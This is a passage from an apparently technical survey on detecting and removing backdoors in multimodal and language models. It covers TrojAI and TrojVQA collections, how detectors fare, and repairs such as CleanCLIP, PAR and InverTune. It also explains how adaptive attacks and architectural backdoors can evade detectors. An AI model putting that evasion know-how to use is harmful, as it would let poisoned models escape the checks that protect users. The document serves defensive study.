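| 2.85% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |
| 5.71% | 94.5% | 1.000 |

At the two lowest poisoning rates, the average is below the threshold, so a typical model would pass as clean. The lowest rate is about five poisoned examples among 3,439. Detection is best where the attack is most dangerous, as Ge and colleagues stress, but at a poisoning rate of 0.57% the backdoor works on almost half of triggered inputs and the average is only slightly above the threshold.

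The TrojAI evaluators also tested detectors on text-only models that the programme had trained but excluded because their backdoors were too weak. In the question answering round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs to be included, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors built for the strong backdoors did nearly as well on the weak ones, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

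The result was different for large language models. The evaluators had 12 rejected models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors had perfect AUCs on the official test set, but their AUCs on these 12 models varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. A perfect score on strong backdoors therefore didn't guarantee a good score on weaker ones, though with only 12 models, a few misjudgments can change the AUC a lot.

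A backdoor can be strong even when the poisoning rate is low. Qiu and colleagues planted patch backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 11% of the training data, and the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. ABS, a trigger inversion method that looks for a few compromised neurons, detected none of them, and its scores were about the same as on clean models. It did detect backdoors planted by poisoning half of the data, perhaps because heavier poisoning concentrates the backdoor in fewer neurons. A collection should therefore vary the poisoning rate separately from the success rate.

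### Attackers who know the detector

The tests so far have not included attackers who were trying to evade the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, and attackers can learn a lot from published methods. Reese and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse pattern in which adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection missed every trojaned model when the attacker had full knowledge of its meta-classifier and ten queries, and the models lost hardly any accuracy or attack success. A version designed to resist such attacks uses a randomly chosen meta-classifier, which the defender keeps secret and can replace. Its average AUC over nine combinations of task and attack was 0.96 without an adaptive attack and 0.89 with one, and its lowest score under adaptive attack was 0.76. None of these models was multimodal.

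Two of the detectors for multimodal models have been tested against adaptive attacks by their own designers. Ge and colleagues trained ShadowCast models under increasing pressure to look normal to EntropyScan. Without this pressure, the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time and the average A was 0.906. Under the strongest pressure, the success rate fell to 70.3% and the average A to 0.813.

Ge and colleagues conclude that EntropyScan is resilient, because hiding from it weakens the backdoor. But the average score of 0.813 is barely above the threshold of 0.8, so some of the individual models may well have passed as clean, and they don't report how many did. They also stopped at a setting where the score was still falling. An attacker could go further, and might accept a backdoor that works 70% of the time.

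AMDET did better in its own test. Wang and colleagues trained encoders to suppress assimilation, the similarity among tokens that AMDET looks for. The attack still succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and AMDET's recall stayed between 96.0% and 97.5%. (They say they trained 75 models per setting, but two of the three recall figures don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 75.)

The published results give the attack's success rate, the detector's recall and how well it recovered the target, but not how similar the tokens were afterwards. If the attack barely reduced assimilation, the high recall shows only that this attempt at evasion failed. AMDET also relies on changes in meaning and a comparison with a reference model, and the attacker in this test didn't try to disguise either signal. Wang and colleagues report no false positive rate for this test.

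When designers test their own detector against an adaptive attack, a successful evasion proves that the detector is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the attack may have been poor. The designers choose the attack, decide how hard to tune it, and usually publish a defence that survives. A real attacker can keep adjusting a model until one version gets past the detector. Results from a separate team that gets credit for breaking the detector would be much stronger evidence.

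Many detectors have not been tested against attackers who try to evade them. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try an attacker who imitates the singular values of clean adapters, so even their results on known attacks apply only to attackers who take no precautions against detection.

### Backdoors outside the learned weights

All the backdoors described so far are in a model's learned weights. An attacker who supplies the model's code can instead put one in the architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations that use the weights. The attacker adds a path that stays inactive on ordinary inputs and changes the output when the trigger appears. Retraining alters the weights but not the path, so the backdoor can survive even if the user retrains the model from scratch.

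This undermines any detector that reads only the weights, because they may contain no trace of the backdoor. Methods that run the model could still detect the backdoor's effects, but a learned classifier would need suitable training examples. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that meta-classifiers depend heavily on which attacks their training models cover. A trigger search may also fail if the added path gives the optimisation no useful gradient.

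TrojAI explored architectural backdoors among other kinds, but TrojVQA and the collections used to test AMDET, EntropyScan and HalluProbe contain only backdoors trained into the weights. There is therefore no evidence on how those detectors would handle an architectural backdoor. The most direct precaution is to load the weights into a trusted copy of the official code instead of running the code supplied with them. This removes any extra path in the supplied code, but not a backdoor in the weights.

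## How should a shared collection be used to test a defence?

Detectors can do well on familiar attacks and badly on new ones, so a published score means little unless the reader knows which models the testers used and how they split them between training and testing. A shared collection such as TrojVQA gives teams the same models, but their scores may not be comparable if they split the collection differently.

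### TrojAI's hidden tests

In TrojAI, NIST never sent the hidden test models to the teams. Each team uploaded its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. As Reese and colleagues describe, NIST's server ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could fix crashes on a separate server that held only a few public models.

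They could have let teams download the test models and submit answers, but people could then have inspected the models by hand, and the aim was to develop automatic tools. The *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), a public competition, did accept answers. In one track, entrants submitted the triggers they had reconstructed, and the organisers compared these with the real ones. This format is simpler to run, but entrants could do part of the work by hand.

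For an official TrojAI result, the container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so anyone with the container can test the same method on a later collection.

The programme ran in rounds that were meant to get harder. Over time, the organisers published fewer labelled models to encourage detectors that need little calibration. In some cases they released just one clean and one trojaned model.

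| Kind of model | Published | Hidden test set | Withheld set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment models, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Sentiment models, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

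### Choosing the score

TrojAI's first main metric, cross-entropy, could rank a worse detector above a better one. For one model it is −ln(probability that the detector gave to the correct verdict), and the score is the average over all models. Suppose one detector gives every trojaned model a probability of 0.6 and every clean one 0.4. It separates them perfectly, but its cross-entropy is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A second detector answers 0.99 or 0.01 and is wrong about 5% of the models of each kind. Its cross-entropy is

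0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.24

Lower is better, so the second detector ranks higher despite its mistakes. The leaderboard also displayed the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, which has the same problem here (0.16 for the first detector and 0.05 for the second). AUC ranks the two correctly, with 1.00 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

AUC counts all false positive rates equally, but someone scanning a public repository needs a very low one and would learn more from the recall at a false positive rate of, say, 1%. That recall can't be measured on a small collection. TrojVQA's test set has 80 clean models, so one false alarm is already a rate of 1.25%.

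### What secrecy can and cannot prevent

If the test models are hidden, a team can't train on the test answers or adjust its detector by hand for each model. But it can still tune the detector to the test set through repeated submissions, which Reese and colleagues compare to "a sort of manual gradient ascent".

The risk is greater when the test set is small. At one submission every 12 hours, a team would take about 50 days to submit 100 detectors that assign their scores at random. On the 12 hidden language models from April 2024, if half were trojaned, the best of the 100 would have a better than even chance of reaching an AUC of at least 0.92. On the 288 hidden image classifiers from December 2020, the best would typically reach only about 0.58.

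The withheld set guards against this, but the rounds on large language models had none. The *Trojan Detection Challenge* dealt with the problem by separating practice from the final test. Entrants could submit five times a day for about three months, up to 450 times in total, and those scores did not count towards the final ranking. The test phase followed in the last week.

Keeping the test models hidden also doesn't help if the collection is flawed. The same people built TrojAI's public and hidden models by the same methods. If they had trained the trojaned models for longer than the clean ones, a detector that merely recognised long training would have done well on both sets. A hidden test set is also fixed before detectors are submitted, so it can't include attacks adapted to them.

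### How a random split can mislead

TrojVQA comes with a test set, but Walmer's script for splitting the collection saves the correct label in a file next to each test model. The test is therefore blind only if users don't look at those files.

Researchers often use cross-validation instead of a fixed test part, since it lets them test on every model. If they assign the models to folds at random, they can put the same backdoor on both sides. In TrojVQA, every dual-key model has nine siblings with the same backdoor. With five random folds, each sibling has about a four-in-five chance of being in the training folds. The chance that all nine are missing from them is roughly

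0.2⁹ = 0.0000005

or one in two million. Practically every backdoor in the test fold therefore also occurs in training. A classifier that reads weights could learn that the final-layer row for "wallet" is unusual in some trojaned models, and then recognise their siblings. It would have learned nothing about a backdoor with the answer "ladder".

The weight histogram that Walmer and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.57 both with random folds and with new triggers. This doesn't show that random folds are harmless, because an AUC barely above the 0.5 expected from chance left little performance for them to inflate.

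Sur and colleagues used the same cross-validation protocol, so TIJO's AUC of 0.92 also comes from folds that shared backdoors, although its classifier never receives the triggers.

The fixed split is much better, but it has some gaps too:

- There are only eight solid colours for the 12 datasets with solid patches. The script separates datasets, not colours, so the same colour can turn up in both parts.
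- According to *Trojan VQA*, the models with only an optimised patch as trigger reuse the patches from the dual-key models. Anyone who builds a detector on one group and tests it on the other should split by patch as well.
- For each combination of architecture and object detector there are six clean models, which differ only in their random seed. Four go into the building part and two into the test part. The clean test models are thus close copies of models the detector has already seen, and may produce fewer false alarms than clean models trained on other data.

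### Holding out more than single models

The remedy is to decide what the detector should handle, then keep every example of it out of the part of the collection used to build the detector.

| Held out | What the test measures | Possible with TrojVQA? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole poisoned datasets | Detection of the same kind of backdoor with a new patch, word and answer | Yes, with the supplied script |
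| A type of attack | Detection of a kind of trigger absent from the building models | Yes, for example by building on single-key models and testing on dual-key ones |
| An architecture | Detection in an unfamiliar design | Yes, by building on nine architectures and testing on the tenth |
| A task | Detection in models that do a different job | No, all 840 models answer questions from the same dataset |

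Each row tests something different, and a detector can pass one test and fail another. For example, the detectors for LoRA adapters lost very different amounts of accuracy depending on which attack the testers left out.

A tester can also hold out both triggers and an architecture, so that the test models are new in both respects. TrojVQA has only eight dual-key models for each architecture, which is too few to conclude much from, but the tester can repeat the exercise ten times, leaving out a different architecture each time, and so use all 80. The repeats would add little computation for TIJO, because its slow step, the search, has to run only once per model, and the logistic regression takes almost no time to refit.

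Designers who have choices to make should split the building part again. Sur and colleagues tried four classifiers on TIJO's measurements. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.924, two others scored 0.923 and 0.915, and a random forest scored 0.876. Choosing the best of four adds little bias when the top three are this close. Many such choices together can still noticeably inflate the score, so designers should make them all on one set of models and report the result on another.

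### Base rates

A detector's precision is much lower in a public repository, where perhaps one model in a hundred is trojaned, than in a collection where half are. If π is the share of trojaned models, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

On CLIP encoders with a text target, Wang and colleagues' detector AMDET caught 91.7% of the trojaned models and flagged 13.3% of the clean ones. With one trojaned model in 100, this gives

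0.917 × 0.01 / (0.917 × 0.01 + 0.133 × 0.99) = 0.065

Only about 6.5% of the flagged models would be trojaned.

| Share of models that are trojaned | AMDET's precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |

The detector would still be of some use, because a model that passed would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being trojaned, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. But with 1 in 100 models trojaned, the false positive rate would have to fall from 13.3% to about 0.9% for half of the detector's alarms to be correct.

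Few studies have tested enough clean models to establish a rate that low. Ge and colleagues report no false alarms from EntropyScan on 96 clean models. If its false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 96 models is (1 − f)⁹⁶. This falls to 5% when f is 3.1%, so a rate of about 3% remains plausible. If one model in 100 is trojaned, only about a quarter of the alarms from a detector with that rate would be correct, even if it caught every trojaned model.

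The table applies the same reasoning to the other detectors for multimodal models. The third column gives the false positive rate at which a detector would have had only a 5% chance of raising as few false alarms as it did. The last column gives the precision at that rate, assuming that the detector keeps its measured recall and that one model in 100 is trojaned.

| Detector | False alarms | False positive rate could be as high as | Precision at that rate |
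|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 2 of 111 | 5.6% | 15% |
| SEER | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 14% |
| AMDET, CLIP with text target | 40 of 300 | 17% | 5% |
| AMDET, SigLIP with text target | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 45% |
| CLIP-Inspector | 1 of 10 | 39% | 2% |
| EntropyScan | 0 of 96 | 3.1% | 24% |
| HalluProbe | 5 of 72 | 14% | 6% |

(The AMDET and HalluProbe counts are estimates from the published precision and recall.)

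These figures are pessimistic, and the true rates may be much lower, but nobody has yet shown that they are. AMDET's result on SigLIP is the strongest in the table, though it still missed a fifth of the trojaned SigLIP encoders. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no false alarms among n clean models can rule out false-alarm rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean models, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the clean models resemble those the defender will meet, which may not hold if the clean models are close copies of one another.

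### Sampling error

An AUC is an estimate too, and would come out differently with another sample of models. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ trojaned and n₀ clean models, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁·n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random trojaned models both score above one clean model, estimated as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one trojaned model scores above two clean ones, estimated as 2A²/(1 + A).

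An AUC of 0.92 measured on 80 clean and 80 trojaned models, as in TrojVQA's dual-key test part, has a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval from about 0.88 to 0.96. With ten models of each kind, the standard error is 0.066 and the interval runs from 0.79 to the maximum of 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 on 20 models could therefore be nearly perfect or fairly mediocre.

The formula assumes that the models are independent, but TrojVQA's are not, because its 80 trojaned test models contain only eight different attacks. In the extreme case where ten models with the same attack always get the same score, they would provide no more information than one, so n₁ would effectively be 8. The standard error would then be 0.067, about as large as with ten models of each kind. The real value lies between 0.023 and 0.067, depending on how much the attack determines the score.

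The same calculation for TIJO, with 160 clean models and 160 trojaned ones from 16 poisoned datasets, gives a standard error between 0.016 and 0.047. Sur and colleagues report a spread of 0.02 across their folds, but those folds all contain much the same attacks, so the spread can't show how much the result would vary with new attacks.

TIJO's lead over methods that score about 0.5 holds under any of these assumptions. A future detector that scored 0.94 on the same collection would be harder to judge. The best approach would be to run both detectors on the same models, then repeatedly draw random samples of whole poisoned datasets, with all their models, and count how often the new detector scores higher. Sampling individual models instead would make the difference look more certain than it is.

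### What a convincing test needs

The clean models should match the trojaned ones, as they largely do in TrojVQA and in EntropyScan's test, but they should also vary among themselves, as real models do. CLIP-Inspector was tested with only one clean model per image dataset, and the datasets differ greatly. Jindal and colleagues report an accuracy of 98% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and 37% on aircraft types. A false alarm might therefore reflect the dataset or an unlucky training run. Several clean models per dataset, with different seeds and training times, would help to separate the two.

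Designers should test a detector on attacks they did not use to build or tune it, and fix its threshold before they see the test scores. HalluProbe comes closest, since its threshold stayed the same for new base models and attacks. The weight histogram was tested on new triggers but TIJO was not, and neither TIJO nor SEER had a threshold fixed in advance.

A test also needs enough models and enough separate attacks among them. AMDET is well ahead in the number of models, with 3,600 encoders, but these come from only three base models.

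An attacker, preferably a separate team, should have a chance to adapt to the detector. AMDET and EntropyScan have been tested this way only by their own designers, and Sur and colleagues left adaptive attacks on TIJO to future work.

Finally, someone other than the designers should run the finished detector on models whose labels the designers don't know. None of these multimodal detectors has had such a test. A first step would be to run TIJO, unchanged, on TrojVQA's test split, even though its labels are public.

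## Can a backdoor be removed once it is found?

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the model. If the model is a fine-tuned copy of an official release, the safest course is to fine-tune that release again on trusted data. Removing the backdoor matters when the defender lacks the data or computing power to do that.

The best methods cut attack success on CLIP-style encoders from over 90% to a few per cent or less, and usually lower accuracy by two to five percentage points. Results on models that generate text are much weaker. The defender cannot show in either case that the backdoor is completely gone.

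Reese and colleagues sort the available methods into three groups. A system can reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger, clean every input before the model receives it (by blurring images, for example), or correct the model itself. Rejecting or cleaning inputs leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### Scoring a repair

A repair should lower the attack success rate and leave normal accuracy unchanged. Either goal is trivial without the other, since random weights contain no backdoor and an untouched model loses no accuracy. TrojAI therefore combined them in one score, called fidelity:

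fidelity = [ (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before ] × [ accuracy after / accuracy before ]

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 90% to 9% and accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers fidelity. Large language models have no single accuracy figure, so TrojAI used their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

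As in the detection rounds, NIST built the models and ran the tests. Each team's program received an unlabelled model, sometimes with a few examples, and returned a repaired version. NIST then tested that version on ordinary and triggered inputs. One track allowed any method, including screening inputs while the model runs, and another accepted only changes to the weights.

Fidelity gives equal weight to a tenth of the attack surviving and a tenth of the accuracy being lost. Someone guarding a power station would not consider these equally bad. Reese and colleagues let users set their own limits for each.

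### What the TrojAI teams achieved

The leaderboard for large language models had seven entries in late 2024. Four of them show the range.

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 53% | 51% | 0.51 |
| "trojai-example", apparently the organisers' sample | 76% | 59% | 59% | 0.45 |
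| Lowest remaining attack success | 41% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 |

The best entry scored only 0.09 higher than a program that returned every model unchanged would have, and three of the seven entries scored lower than that. Such a program would score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each trojaned one, for an average of about 0.43, because the published averages imply that about 57% of the models were trojaned. The averages also imply that the backdoors worked about 80% of the time before repair. The entry that suppressed the backdoors most also reduced the models' accuracy on MMLU to 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions.

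Removal worked much better on image classifiers. SRI International built a separate network that takes the suspect model's activations on both the current picture and 300 reference pictures. The network either rejects the current picture or replaces its activations with corrected ones. SRI trained the network on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures for each.

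| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI network, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI network, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The accompanying text gives the last figure as 0.94. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different domain. The correction also has to run alongside the model, so anyone who copies only the weights gets a model with the backdoor still in it.

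Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The programme's methods reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. The programme has no mitigation results for multimodal models.

### Fine-tuning CLIP on clean pairs

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found that the obvious repair for a CLIP model, continuing its ordinary training on clean pictures and captions, hardly works. They trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs, of which 1,500 had a trigger in the picture and a caption about a banana. Further training on 100,000 clean pairs lowered the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.9% to 99.8%. The clean pairs never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

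CleanCLIP adds a second loss that handles pictures and text separately. The defender makes an altered copy of each picture, by changing its colours or rotating it, for example, and an altered copy of each caption, by swapping or replacing words. Training then pulls each item towards its own altered copy and pushes it away from the others:

total loss = λ₁·(picture–caption loss) + λ₂·(picture–picture and caption–caption loss)

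The second part makes the encoder describe a picture by what is in it, without using any caption. This weakens the link between the trigger and "banana".

| Losses used in fine-tuning | Patch, attack success | Blended pattern, attack success | Accuracy, patch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 99.5% | 19.1% |
| Picture–caption only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 18.5% |
| Separate losses only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
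| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 18.1% |

The separate losses remove nearly all of the backdoor, but they also make the model lose some of its ability to match pictures to text. The picture–caption loss preserves that ability but apparently also preserves some of the backdoor.

Accuracy is low throughout because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million pairs, and cleaned it with 250,000 pairs. Attack success fell from 94.6% to 17%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

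The result depends on the cleaning data in ways that a defender can't predict. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time, but the blended pattern worked only 5.9% of the time. When the clean pairs came from a dataset not used in pretraining, the patch's success rate was 29.3% with COCO and 2.5% with SBU Captions. The order was reversed for the blended pattern, which had a success rate of 0% with COCO and 19.7% with SBU Captions.

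A defender who needs only a classifier for one set of categories can take the easier option of fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled photographs. Doing this with 50,000 ImageNet photographs cut attack success to 0.2% or less for all four attacks tested. But fine-tuning adapts the encoder to one task, and much of CLIP's value lies in handling categories it never trained on.

### Moving the embeddings away

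CleanCLIP's results depended partly on the choice of trigger. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the random-noise trigger used in earlier tests with coloured stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked", and CleanCLIP did much worse. They suspect that the altered copies CleanCLIP trains on already include something like random noise, so it partly trains against noise triggers by accident. Adding stripes to the alterations worked against a blended stripe trigger but not against the text trigger, so a defender would have to guess the trigger in advance.

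Their own method, PAR, avoids assumptions about the trigger by forcing the model to abandon its old embeddings. For each encoder it measures how far the embeddings of clean data have moved:

S = average of ‖φ(x) − φₚ(x)‖² = 2 − 2 × (average cosine similarity)

Here φₚ is the poisoned encoder and φ the one under repair. The loss is

total loss = (ordinary CLIP loss) − ½·(S for images + S for text)

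and each S counts only until it reaches a threshold τ. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08. The new embeddings are therefore roughly at right angles to the old ones. (The method pushes on the embeddings, and the weights change as a consequence.) Beyond the threshold, only the ordinary loss remains, and it brings pictures and captions back together in their new positions. The clean data contains no triggered pictures, so nothing in it rebuilds the old link between trigger and target.

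A TrojAI team used a similar idea on single-task models. Its method, Selective Amnesia, retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then trains it on the task again.

The table gives attack success on ImageNet for CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, cleaned with 250,000 pairs.

| Trigger | Before | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
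| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Blended text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| BadCLIP (patch optimised against the model) | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

Accuracy fell from between 57% and 59% before cleaning to about 53% after either PAR or CleanCLIP. PAR is clearly better at removing the backdoor, but the striped patch still works on two in five images, even though Singh and colleagues used that attack to choose τ. They chose a value that kept accuracy level with CleanCLIP's. A higher τ removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy further.

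Collecting 250,000 clean pairs is also expensive, so the researchers tried computer-generated pictures with captions. They used a model with a different image encoder, ViT-B/32, whose accuracy was 59.8% before cleaning. After cleaning with real pairs, the striped patch succeeded 50.1% of the time and accuracy was 54.4%. With the same number of synthetic pairs, the patch succeeded 15.9% of the time and accuracy was 50.0%. With twice as many, the figures were 3.7% and 48.0%. TrojAI's fidelity formula gives 0.45, 0.70 and 0.77 for the three cases, so by that measure the extra removal is worth the lost accuracy.

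### Finding the trigger first

CleanCLIP and PAR use no information about the particular backdoor. *InverTune* first tries to identify the backdoor's target and trigger, then changes only the neurons that respond to that trigger.

To find the attacker's target class, the method computes one small change that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. In a trojaned model, the mistakes are concentrated in the target class, so the method picks the class whose share of predictions rises most. In a model with the target "mushroom", the share of "mushroom" predictions rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

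Trigger inversion then looks for a mask and pattern that move pictures towards the text "mushroom" while changing their appearance as little as possible. The recovered triggers worked on 76% to 91% of pictures, depending on the attack.

The last step compares the model's activations on clean pictures and on the same pictures with the recovered trigger. It selects the layers with unusually large differences, groups their neurons by how they respond, and tunes only the group that reacts to the trigger:

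loss = Σ (activation on clean picture − activation on triggered picture)² + β·(change in picture–text similarity)²

The first term stops these neurons from responding to the trigger. The second preserves the model's normal behaviour. Without it (β = 0), accuracy fell to 0.12%. The method uses 50,000 ImageNet pictures in all, but the tuning step needs only 64.

Each cell gives attack success and then accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

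| Attack | Before | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 87.7 / 58.2 | 4.6 / 51.9 | 6.0 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 56.1 |
| Blended pattern | 96.4 / 58.7 | 52.4 / 51.4 | 0.2 / 54.2 | 0.1 / 53.5 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 82.6 / 58.3 | 36.7 / 51.4 | 22.9 / 52.0 | 0.3 / 54.3 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 96.2 / 58.6 | 25.0 / 51.5 | 4.5 / 53.9 | 0.1 / 54.8 |
| BadEncoder | 80.1 / 53.1 | 5.2 / 55.3 | 2.3 / 54.3 | 1.0 / 55.8 |
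| BadCLIP | 98.4 / 58.3 | 75.2 / 54.2 | 17.8 / 51.0 | 0.5 / 55.3 |

InverTune also tested skipping the inversion and tuning the neurons against the general error-causing change from the first step. Attack success then averaged 53%, compared with well under 1% for the full method, so knowing roughly what the trigger does evidently helps a great deal.

The comparison with PAR is less reliable. *InverTune* reports that BadCLIP still has a 76.4% success rate after PAR on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, while Singh and colleagues report 18.2% for the same defence, attack and encoder. The two groups used different targets (mushroom and banana) and poisoning rates (0.3% and 0.5%), and perhaps different settings for PAR.

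The six attacks used to test InverTune also leave out the striped patch, the triangles and the text, which were among the hardest triggers for PAR. InverTune's first step chooses the target from a list of classes, so it could miss a target that is not on the list. The method also assumes that the backdoor is in the image encoder, so a backdoor in the text encoder would need a different search.

### Models that generate text

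*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that protects a model during fine-tuning on data that may contain poisoned examples. The method suits honest trainers working with data they don't fully trust, but it doesn't repair a finished model from someone else.

The method gives the model two views of each training picture, the original and a copy in which a random patch covering 1% to 5% of the area is masked, scrambled or replaced with noise. The question stays the same. A backdoored answer should be almost identical for both views, because the trigger dictates it, while an ordinary answer should vary a little in wording. The training loss is

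total = (ordinary loss) + λ₁·(difference between the views' internal features) + λ₂·(similarity between the views' output probabilities) + λ₃·(penalty for overconfidence)

The λ₂ term targets the backdoor by penalising answers that don't change when a small patch of the picture disappears. A correct description shouldn't change much either, so the term also penalises good answers.

Fang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data with the target word "banana". The results below are for OpenFlamingo captioning COCO pictures, with caption quality again measured by CIDEr.

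| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | CIDEr, no defence | CIDEr, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Patch | 98.9% | 48.7% | 1.5 | 45.5 |
| Blended pattern | 98.5% | 58.6% | 1.9 | 41.3 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Warping | 96.7% | 45.8% | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| Trigger that varies with the picture | 98.1% | 27.1% | 80.4 | 84.6 |
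| Dual-key | 98.9% | 30.7% | 79.6 | 83.7 |

Even with the defence, the backdoors work on between a quarter and three-fifths of triggered inputs. Two other models, Otter and BLIP-2, had similar attack success rates, from 31% to 60%. An older method, Fine-Pruning, did worse, leaving an attack success rate of 71.3% against the patch on a second dataset, compared with 53.0% for the new method.

The patch and blended attacks are odd test cases because the undefended models have CIDEr caption scores below 2. If those scores come from clean pictures, as the experiment's description suggests, these models can barely write a caption and would fail the most basic check. The large gains in caption quality after the defence are therefore weak evidence that it can repair a stealthy backdoor. The other four attacks are more realistic, and the defence cuts their success rates by 51 to 71 percentage points.

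The dual-key result is encouraging. The method never alters the text, so breaking the link to the image trigger may be enough to disable such a backdoor. But Fang and colleagues give only one success rate per attack, so their tables don't show whether the backdoor required both keys.

### What other models can add

Most of these repairs start from one suspect model and a supply of clean data. SRI instead used labelled collections of models to learn the repair itself, for traffic sign classifiers and, with Tele-LoRA, for text-only language models. In Tele-LoRA, a small network takes a model's activations on harmless sentences and predicts the weights of a LoRA adapter that should suppress the backdoor. The network has only 30,000 learnable parameters, so a few known trojaned models are enough to train it. Reese and colleagues report that it transferred to models with a different number of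 layers when the task was resisting jailbreaks.

Another approach treats the backdoor as a direction in weight space. Subtracting one version of a model's weights from another gives a direction, and moving the model's weights backwards along it weakens whatever behaviour the difference encodes. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applies this method to CLIP and finds that a backdoor is separable from the model's ordinary knowledge. The method needs about a hundredth of the clean data that earlier CLIP defences use. If the trigger is unknown, the defender must first approximate it by inversion. Yang, Zhou and colleagues use the same principle to repair LLaVA's projector.

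Averaging is simpler. Suppose n models are fine-tuned copies of the same original W₀ and each adds its own change dₖ. Their average is

W₀ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

Averaging a backdoored model's weights with those of other models can weaken the backdoor. If only one of five models has a particular backdoor, the average contains a fifth of the weight change that causes it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes this method for text-only models, taking the other models from public repositories. Those models can have backdoors of their own, as long as the triggers differ. Averaging also shrinks, by the same factor, the weight change behind any useful skill that only one of the models has.

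Merging CLIP models can also introduce a backdoor. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) considers a defender who wants to combine the skills of several CLIP-based image classifiers, each trained for a different task, by merging them without knowing whether any is trojaned. The defence has to prevent a trojaned classifier from compromising the merged model.

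Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In one version for image classifiers, the teacher is the suspect model after a little fine-tuning on clean data, and the student learns to match its attention. Reese and colleagues note that this needs only 5% of the clean training data. This version doesn't need a second supplier, but the teacher may still have part of the backdoor.

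A collection of clean and trojaned models is also useful for testing repairs, but the experiments with CleanCLIP, PAR, InverTune and the patch-based defence did not use TrojVQA. Testers could apply a repair to TrojVQA's 240 clean models to measure how much damage it does when there is no backdoor to remove. Because the triggers in its dual-key models are known, they could also test the word and the patch separately to see whether a repair breaks the link to one or both.

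### Why a low success rate is not proof

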